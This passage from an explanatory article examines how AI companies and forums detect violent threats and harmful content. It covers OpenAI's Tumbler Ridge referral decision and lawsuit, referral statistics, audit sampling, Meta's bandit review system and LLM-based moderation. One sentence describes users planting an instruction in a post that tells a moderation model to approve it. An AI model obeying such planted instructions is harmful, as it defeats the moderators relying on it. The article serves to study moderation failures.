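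The software did miss the shooter's second account. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, but it discovered this one only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what the shooter wrote there.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for referrals. They now cover a user who poses an imminent risk but has not discussed a target, a means and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

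In her letter of 26 February, she dated the work on these criteria to "several months" earlier, so it apparently began before the shooting. New criteria help with an old case only if someone reviews it again, and she mentions no such review in the letter. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that OpenAI later received a request to re-examine cases it had already flagged.

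In the letter, OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town's residents in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the authorities.

### British Columbia's lawsuit

On 21 September 2026, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) lists eight claims in the complaint, including negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. The province wants OpenAI to cover public costs such as emergency services and a new school.

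OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged and banned the account and didn't tell the police. The complaint also alleges that reviewers concluded the user was a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that the company's leaders overruled them. No court has tested this allegation. The province wrote its complaint without the chat logs and plans to amend it if OpenAI has to produce them.

The claim about failing to warn the police relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that therapists can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of someone during a conversation, while an AI system is "just literally having the conversation".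 That is a reasonable objection to treating ChatGPT as a therapist, but it is weaker here because OpenAI's employees had read the chats and formed opinions about them.

The complaint also asserts that one phone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. A call might have done so, depending on what the police would have found in the summer of 2025 and what they could lawfully have done about it.

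Sharma counted this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against OpenAI in that court. When the province sued, OpenAI had not yet responded to the substance of any of the cases and wanted to argue them in British Columbia instead.

### What more than 200 referrals can and can't show

OpenAI said in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post gave no figure for any earlier quarter.

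According to Wall Street Journal reporting carried by Mint, OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year when its staff debated the criteria in the summer of 2025. More than 200 in a quarter is a rate of over 800 a year, or at least 27 times as many. Violence among ChatGPT's users is unlikely to have grown that much in a year, so most of the increase probably comes from looser criteria, better detection or more users.

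The number of referrals doesn't reveal how well the system works. The table describes two imaginary companies that could both report 200.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users | 200 | 1,000 |
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals of dangerous users | 150 | 20 |
| Dangerous users missed | 50 | 980 |
| Precision | 75% | 10% |
| Recall | 75% | 2% |

We would need to know how many referrals were mistakes and how many dangerous users OpenAI missed to tell which company it resembles. The number of flags would also help show how much reviewers discard before anyone calls the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post has no breakdown by outcome or place and no count of banned accounts.

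If politicians and journalists start to treat the number of referrals as a measure of safety, OpenAI could easily improve its figure by referring weaker cases to the police. This would be another example of Goodhart's law, and police officers would have to read the false alarms.

OpenAI's post links to news reports about two cases. In one, the company gave the FBI information about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators couldn't tell whether he raised the idea himself or went along with something the chatbot wrote.

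There is some evidence about misses, but not enough to calculate a rate. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that a British public inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport examined a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers had allegedly used AI tools. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the inquiry that the number wasn't surprising given how many people use ChatGPT. The report doesn't give the number of attackers' accounts that a company had flagged beforehand.

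OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to giving error rates. Its existing *Trust & transparency* page instead reports government requests to the company, including 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026.

The October post also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence. Ending a chat early might interrupt a dangerous train of thought, but it also gives reviewers less evidence for deciding whether the person is serious.

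### A threat in a diary

A similar case in Florida involved Anthropic's assistant, Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, a user wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, a human reviewer read it, and the company told the police, who arrested a woman at her home without incident. She now faces a felony charge.

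In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) reports that the county sheriff said the user had admitted using Claude like a diary. If she thought of it that way, she may not have expected anyone to read the threat, including the people it was about. The threat could still have been dangerous, because people can write real plans in a diary. But a reviewer of private chats can't infer that the writer wanted someone to see a threat, as they could if it had been posted on a forum.

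Privacy could also matter in court. The Florida law covers threats made "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A judge may have to decide whether a chat with Claude qualifies. It might, since Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged chats.

According to the arrest report, Anthropic monitors chats for "key phrases" and threatening content, but this police description may simplify a more complicated system. The passages of Anthropic's policies that Tom's Hardware quotes cover when the company may disclose a chat, not how it finds one. A list containing "shoot up" would have caught this message, but it would also flag questions about heroin and discussions of films. OpenAI uses blocklists alongside more sophisticated tools, so Anthropic could be doing the same.

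Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to make disclosures that it believes in good faith are reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 uses a narrower test for emergencies, "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". The report lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it doesn't count cases Anthropic reports on its own initiative.

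Referrals to police don't always lead to an arrest. In August, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a user who had threatened its chief executive in a Claude chat and said he had bought a rifle. Police didn't arrest him, and he faced no charges. In another case, OpenAI reported a Florida man who had talked to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation.

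### A test with simulated teenagers

Outsiders can't send fake threats to test which ones reach the police, but they can run a safer version of the test on alerts to parents, which also depend on software flagging a private chat.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, tested parental alerts in ChatGPT's teen mode by opening accounts as teenagers and sending 607 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that newly created accounts linked to a parent's account produced no alerts, even after testers had spent up to an hour on these subjects.

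OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have happened before parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that it had checked with OpenAI before testing that the features had launched. Using new accounts may also have made detection harder, because OpenAI's reviewers consider behaviour over time. Even so, an hour is a long time for a child in real trouble to talk without any alert.

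The researchers also tested whether OpenAI could recognise teenagers who had registered as adults. Over a week they sent 982 prompts with signs of youth, including plain statements that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the separate system that decides which protections apply never moved the accounts into teen mode.

These tests measured misses among simulated teenagers, mostly in conversations about self-harm, so they can't show how often OpenAI misses a user who plans to attack someone else.

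### Should companies call the police sooner?

People who want a lower threshold for referrals can point to the difference in stakes. An unnecessary police visit is unpleasant, but a missed attack can kill several people. Suppose a missed attack is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, *p* is the chance that a user will attack, and *q* is the chance that a referral would prevent it. A referral is then worthwhile if

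*p* × *q* × *L* > 1 − *p*

If *L* is 1,000 and a referral prevents half of all attacks, the company should call the police whenever *p* is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. But among users right at that threshold, 500 of every 501 people referred were never going to attack.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers can tell a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 50,000 by reading a chat. Mint describes a case that makes this doubtful. A Texas teenager spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. Judging only by what journalists have described, his chats were more alarming than the Tumbler Ridge shooter's, so if OpenAI had reported only one of the two, it would probably have picked the teenager.

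A referral might still have been right in his case, since he could have needed help or had access to a gun. OpenAI's investigators wanted to make many more referrals, while its legal team argued for more privacy. The company has also warned that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families.

Some people would take the decision away from the companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that incidents such as Tumbler Ridge show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The B.C. government (2026) has called for clear reporting thresholds for AI companies across Canada.

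In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against lower thresholds. He worries that they would encourage companies to watch users more closely and expose innocent people to police investigations, and that the same rules would presumably spread to email and stored documents. He would start by making companies publish their criteria and the number of cases they report. That would make it easier to hold OpenAI to its own rules, but it wouldn't settle what the rules should be. The problem in June 2025 was the threshold itself, which OpenAI seems to have applied.

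More referrals would include more mistakes. Leyton-Brown cited automated searches for child abuse images, which have caught parents who photographed their own child in the bath. Such mistakes do real harm, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published how often their own referrals are wrong.

The burden on the police is also uncertain. A YouTube manager told the Southport Inquiry that reporting all the hate speech the site removes would be impractical and that the authorities would be "inundated", according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. But hate speech is far more common than credible threats. Two hundred referrals a quarter, spread over several countries, are unlikely to overwhelm the police, although thousands of weak ones could.

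Another fear is that people will stop confiding in AI assistants. Someone with violent thoughts who has read about the Florida arrest may decide to tell Claude nothing, and then neither the assistant nor a reviewer can steer them towards help. Those with serious plans have the most reason to disguise their wording or switch to a model that runs on their own computer. Both reactions are plausible, but neither company seems to have measured them. A fall in violent chats after a well-publicised arrest could mean either that fewer people were planning violence or that they had stopped writing about it where the company could see.

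## Ways to check and correct what the detector selects

An AI company can learn what its software misses only if people read some of the chats the software did not select. The same is true of a forum that relies on a toxicity detector.

### Reading a few conversations at random

A site can reserve some of its moderators' time for conversations picked at random. Every conversation, whatever its score, then has some chance of getting a correct label, which reduces the problem of selective labels.

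The site can't simply pool these conversations with the flagged ones, because the flagged ones would be heavily overrepresented. Instead, each reviewed conversation should count for one over its probability of selection:

estimated number of harmful conversations = sum of *h*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ

The sum covers every reviewed conversation. The value *h*ᵢ is 1 if the moderator judged conversation *i* harmful and 0 if not, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that the site would pick it for review.

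In the earlier example, a forum has 10,000 threads, 100 of them harmful. The detector flags 200 threads, and moderators read them all and find 60 harmful ones. If they also read 490 of the other 9,800, picked at random, and find 2 more, they can estimate how many the detector missed. Every flagged thread was certain to be read, so each harmful one counts once. Each unflagged thread had a 5% chance of being read, so each harmful one found among them counts as 1/0.05, or 20. The estimate is 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 harmful threads, which puts the detector's recall at 60%. Recall would have looked like 100% if the moderators had read only the flagged threads, because they would not have found any the detector missed.

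The method works because each missed thread has a one-in-twenty chance of adding 20 to the total, so it adds 1 on average. But the estimate from a single audit can be far off. About one audit in eight would find none of the 40 missed threads, and about one in seven would find four or more, which would put estimated recall at 43% or lower. The site can use the same weights when it retrains the detector, though the detector would then learn about quiet hostility from two examples, each counted twenty times.

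Random audits work much less well for rare harms. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, reviewing 20 random conversations a day will turn up a harmful one about every 50 days. Estimating the prevalence to within roughly 20% requires about 25 of these, which would take nearly three and a half years. Going 50 days without finding one is little reassurance, since there is a 37% chance of that even at this prevalence.

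Auditors can also be wrong. They shouldn't see the detector's score, because flags strongly influenced what Wikipedia's patrollers decided. TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe a check on the discussion site Slashdot, where members rated moderators' decisions, and moderators whose decisions were often unpopular didn't get the role again. This would exclude careless moderators, but also any who protected an unpopular minority.

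The main drawback of random audits for AI assistants is the loss of privacy. Employees would read the private chats of people who have given no cause for suspicion, and because planned violence is rare, they would have to read a very large number of chats to find any cases.

### Looking harder where misses are likely

A site can find more missed threads by sampling some parts of the forum more heavily. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,800 unflagged threads scored just below the threshold, and that these include 30 of the 40 missed threads. The table shows three ways to allocate the same 490 reviews.

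| Reviews just below the threshold | Reviews elsewhere | Missed threads found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (same rate everywhere) | 440 | 2 | ±28 |
| 180 | 310 | 6 | ±20 |
| 400 | 90 | 12 | ±32 |

Concentrating 400 reviews on threads that score just below the threshold finds six times as many missed threads as sampling evenly, but it gives a worse estimate of the total number missed. Each thread elsewhere then has only about a 1% chance of being reviewed, so each harmful one found there adds 98 to the estimate. A site operator who wants new training examples should therefore concentrate reviews more than one who wants to measure the detector's recall.

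Topics can serve the same purpose as score bands. A forum might sample more heavily from disputes that have gone on for weeks, where civil POV pushing is likely, or from threads in a dialect that the detector handles badly. Such sampling depends on guessing correctly where the misses are, so the forum still has to review some threads that nobody suspects.

### Meta's bandit system

Software can also divide the reviews and adjust the split as results come in. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and one they haven't tried often enough to judge (exploration). In moderation, exploitation means reading conversations with high scores, and exploration means reading others to find out whether the scores are right.

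*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system Meta used to order its review queue. Meta had many risk models, each scoring content for one kind of violation, such as nudity or hate speech. It had once given each kind of violation a fixed share of reviewers' time, then moved to a single general model. That model was more accurate overall, but it was less precise for some violations and slow to respond to new trends.

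The bandit system combines the separate risk models. It learns from reviewers' decisions how far to trust each model, and then adds a margin for uncertainty:

predicted severity = the largest value of (*β*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ) × *x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the score from model *i*, *β*ᵢ is the estimated severity per point of that score, and *u*ᵢ is the margin, which shrinks as reviewers check more of the content the model scores. In the real system, *β*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ also vary by score range.

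Suppose an established model has a *β* of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, while a new one has a *β* of 0.6 and a margin of 0.4. If each gives a different post a score of 1, the new model's post goes first because its total is 1.0 and the other post's is 0.85. If reviewers keep finding such posts harmless, the new model's *β* and margin will both fall, and its posts will move down the queue.

The bandit system helped Meta respond to racist abuse of Black footballers after the European Championship final. The abuse used emojis that were harmless in other contexts, and retraining the existing models would have taken too long. Engineers instead wrote a simple model that looked for these emojis in discussions of football. The bandit system estimated how useful this model was from reviews, updating its estimates every five minutes and giving older decisions less weight.

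In a test in August 2021, reviewers handled 963,908 items chosen by the bandit system and 1,184,526 chosen by the older system. With the same number of reviewers, the bandit system raised Meta's main measure of value by 13%. The 95% confidence interval was 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could have been tiny. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the older system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the bandit system.

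The system explored only content that at least one risk model had already flagged. Exploring could show that a model was better or worse than Meta had thought, but not that all the models were missing the same kind of harm. The system also always picked the item with the highest optimistic estimate, so there were no selection probabilities to use as weights. Thompson sampling, which chooses partly at random, would have supplied them, but it did less well in Meta's simulations. A site using such a system would therefore still need separate random audits to measure the system's recall.

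Later research has studied more realistic versions of the problem. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies how an AI system should choose what to send to human reviewers when they have a backlog and label only what they receive. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) treats moderation as a choice between removing a post automatically and requesting a review, which takes a person's time but gives the system more to learn from. No newer paper seems to report results from a live review queue that deliberately included content its detectors had ignored.

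### Reports, trusted flaggers and timing

User reports can also reveal harm the detector missed, but platforms give people little in return for reporting. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang and colleagues note that YouTube thanks people for a report but never tells them the outcome, while Facebook lets them look it up. They also cite research finding that players of online games reported teammates they blamed for losing.

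A site could give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved correct. The EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for organisations. National regulators accredit "trusted flaggers" with expertise in a kind of illegal content, and platforms must deal with their reports before those of ordinary users. A regulator can suspend an organisation that sends inaccurate reports, so it could lose far more from a false report than an ordinary user, who loses only the moment it takes to send one.

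Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed people from seven of these organisations when the scheme was about a year old. One organisation had spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours on its application. The researchers found that workloads had grown while resources had stayed the same. There were 46 trusted flaggers when they began recruiting, so the scheme can check only a tiny part of what platforms miss. It is also limited to illegal content, which excludes most derailments and all civil POV pushing. Some legal scholars worry about public authorities becoming trusted flaggers, since a government could use the role to get platforms to remove speech on its behalf.

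Timing is a cheaper signal. Some of Wikipedia's administrators wanted to know a thread's age so that they could skip inactive ones, and a site can also look at how quickly a post is spreading. Meta's bandit system values the removal of a harmful post at

(predicted future views + constant) × severity

Only future views count, because removing a post does nothing for people who have already seen it. The constant added to those views protects people who receive a serious threat that hardly anyone else will see. Suppose a threat has a severity of 50 and will get one more view, while an insult has a severity of 1 and will get 20,000. Without the constant, the insult scores 20,000 and the threat 50. With a constant of 1,000, the threat scores about 50,000 and the insult 21,000. The system then gives priority to posts whose value is changing fastest, since an hour's delay matters more for a post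 that is spreading now than for one that will reach the same number of people over a month.

These signals are largely independent of wording, so rewording a post won't change them much. But they can miss somebody who returns to a dispute once a week, always politely, because the thread looks inactive most of the time and never spreads. Signals about the writer are even riskier. Wikipedia's patrollers, for example, relied too heavily on whether an editor had an account.

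### Rules that have nothing to do with toxicity

Better sampling and extra signals can improve a toxicity detector, but moderators also remove a lot of content that isn't toxic. In *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need*, Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2023) examined the rules of three Reddit forums, r/Atheism, r/Movies and r/AskHistorians. Of 41 rules, 37 were too complicated for simple pattern matching, and only 7 of those 37 concerned toxicity. The other 30 covered things like plagiarism, digressions, loaded questions and homework.

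The researchers then searched Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, for models that could enforce each rule. Of the 30 rules that weren't about toxicity, 6 had a suitable model, 13 had one that would need changes, and 11 had none. Even among the 7 toxicity rules, 4 would need a modified model. For example, r/Atheism bans harassment but allows swearing, so an ordinary toxicity detector would flag comments that the moderators permit.

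They also gave the rules of r/AskHistorians, one at a time, to two general-purpose language models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and showed the results to 11 of the forum's 36 active moderators. For 6 of the forum's 23 rules, including those on sources and digressions, the moderators thought neither model did well enough to be useful. They usually wanted precision and recall above 70%, but were open to imperfect tools, and one said that "any help is better than no help". Some cared most about precision, because false alarms would add to their work, while others wanted high recall for urgent problems such as incivility.

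The study counts rules rather than removals. Moderators might remove a hundred insults for every case of plagiarism, and a toxicity detector would then cover much more than 7/37 of their work. The test of the language models was small, with 11 to 13 violations for most rules, and it left out borderline cases. Both models are now long out of date. But the basic point still holds, because even a perfect toxicity detector would miss a polite answer copied from a book.

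### Do models that read the rules still react to the words?

Newer language models can apply a written policy to a whole conversation, and a site can change the policy by editing a sentence instead of retraining a detector. There is some evidence that using these models makes moderation less dependent on banned words. In the Twitch audit, for example, general-purpose models did much better than AutoMod.

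It is harder to tell whether these models interpret a slur correctly when one does appear in their input. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur to insult someone or reclaimed it, using it with pride or affection. The study compared four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective API.

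None of the systems agreed reliably with the community's judgement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only with extra definitions in their instructions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although it was designed to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

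Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma got better at recognising reclaimed use, with its F1 rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated chance of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that it had mostly become more lenient rather than better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that it may have learned some of the difference, but its lower estimates for derogatory uses mean it would also miss more real abuse.

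This hard test doesn't settle the question. The general-purpose models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. Each post also appeared without the surrounding conversation, and the annotators answered assuming that the writer belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would give a current model the whole thread and the policy, then vary the cue and the meaning independently.

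The wording of the policy is another source of error. *Case as Judge* warns that small changes to it can alter a model's decision about the same content. Replacing the model can have a similar effect. *Watch Your Language* (2023), an early test on Reddit, found accuracy of 64% and precision of 83% for the median forum, but performance differed starkly between underlying models. A site can guard against this by retesting the detector on a fixed set of labelled conversations whenever it changes the model or the policy.

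A site can also show the model how moderators decided similar cases. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this by retrieving the five most similar past cases for each new one. It used Jev and Laya, two models that read rules and examples but return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Past cases generally helped Jev choose the right rule. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at separating harmful posts from harmless ones. Jev's stated confidence was sometimes reliable enough to use in deciding which cases a person should check, but Laya's was less useful.

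Past decisions cover only conversations that somebody reviewed, so they may include few examples of quiet hostility. Auditing random conversations could find some of the missing cases.

People can also write posts that manipulate the model, for example by including an instruction to approve the comment. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that written instructions can't guarantee how a model will behave, so the model should only assist human moderators, and people should be able to appeal. They also worry that volunteers who stop applying the rules themselves will lose the expertise to improve them, and that communities will start writing rules to suit the software. Those risks are real, but moderators who can read only a tiny share of conversations have a lot to gain from the model's help.

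### Whether to tell people why they were flagged

An appeal is much more useful if the writer knows why they were flagged, because a wrongly flagged writer can then point out a mistake the site would otherwise miss. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which giving reasons for moderation decisions improved people's attitudes to those decisions and the quality of their later posts. A clear explanation also makes newcomers less likely to leave after a sanction, according to TeBlunthuis and colleagues.

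The argument against disclosure is that it teaches people how to avoid detection. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may not want to reveal a model's instructions because they fear "easier circumvention". Some ConvoWizard users learned how to avoid detection by seeing its warnings.

Whether to disclose why the detector selected a conversation depends on the reason. Disclosure does little damage when people can avoid detection only by stopping the harm, as when a harasser has to leave a victim alone. When people can replace a banned word and keep the insult, disclosure helps them evade the detector, though secrecy would only delay this.

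A sensible compromise would be to tell writers which rule they broke and in which passage, but not give them a live score to test drafts against. Independent auditors could see the scores, thresholds and full instructions. Some people would still learn to evade the detector, but more slowly, and sincere writers would have a specific finding to challenge.

### What Ofcom says about the order of review

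Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, writes codes of practice that set out how online services can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal content. Its 2026 draft consolidated code for services where users share content recommends that large services, and those with several kinds of risk, write internal content policies, but says they "need not publish" them.

The same services should have a policy on which content to review first. It should take account of at least these factors:

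- how to minimise the number of British users who encounter a piece of illegal content
- how severe the harm could be, including harm to children
- how likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger has reported it

The code doesn't set a fixed order or assign weights to the factors. Services can meet their legal duties through other measures, but one that follows all the relevant recommendations counts as complying. Meta lists almost the same factors for its reviews, namely severity, how quickly content is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules.

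This is better than ranking by toxicity alone. But services will usually use a detector to estimate how likely content is to be illegal, so a threat the detector misses will still be low in the queue.

Ofcom also recommends targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. A service that was quick and accurate about the content it reviewed could meet both targets while missing most illegal content. The code asks services to establish how often particular kinds of illegal content occur, but only as far as their internal data and evidence allow. A service could base that figure on complaints and past removals, which would leave out content that both its users and its detectors had missed.

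The recommendations on software that recognises known images of child sexual abuse are more detailed. Services should review the balance between precision and recall at least every six months, and human moderators should check an appropriate proportion of the detected images, starting with those most likely to be false alarms. These checks can't find images that the software missed.
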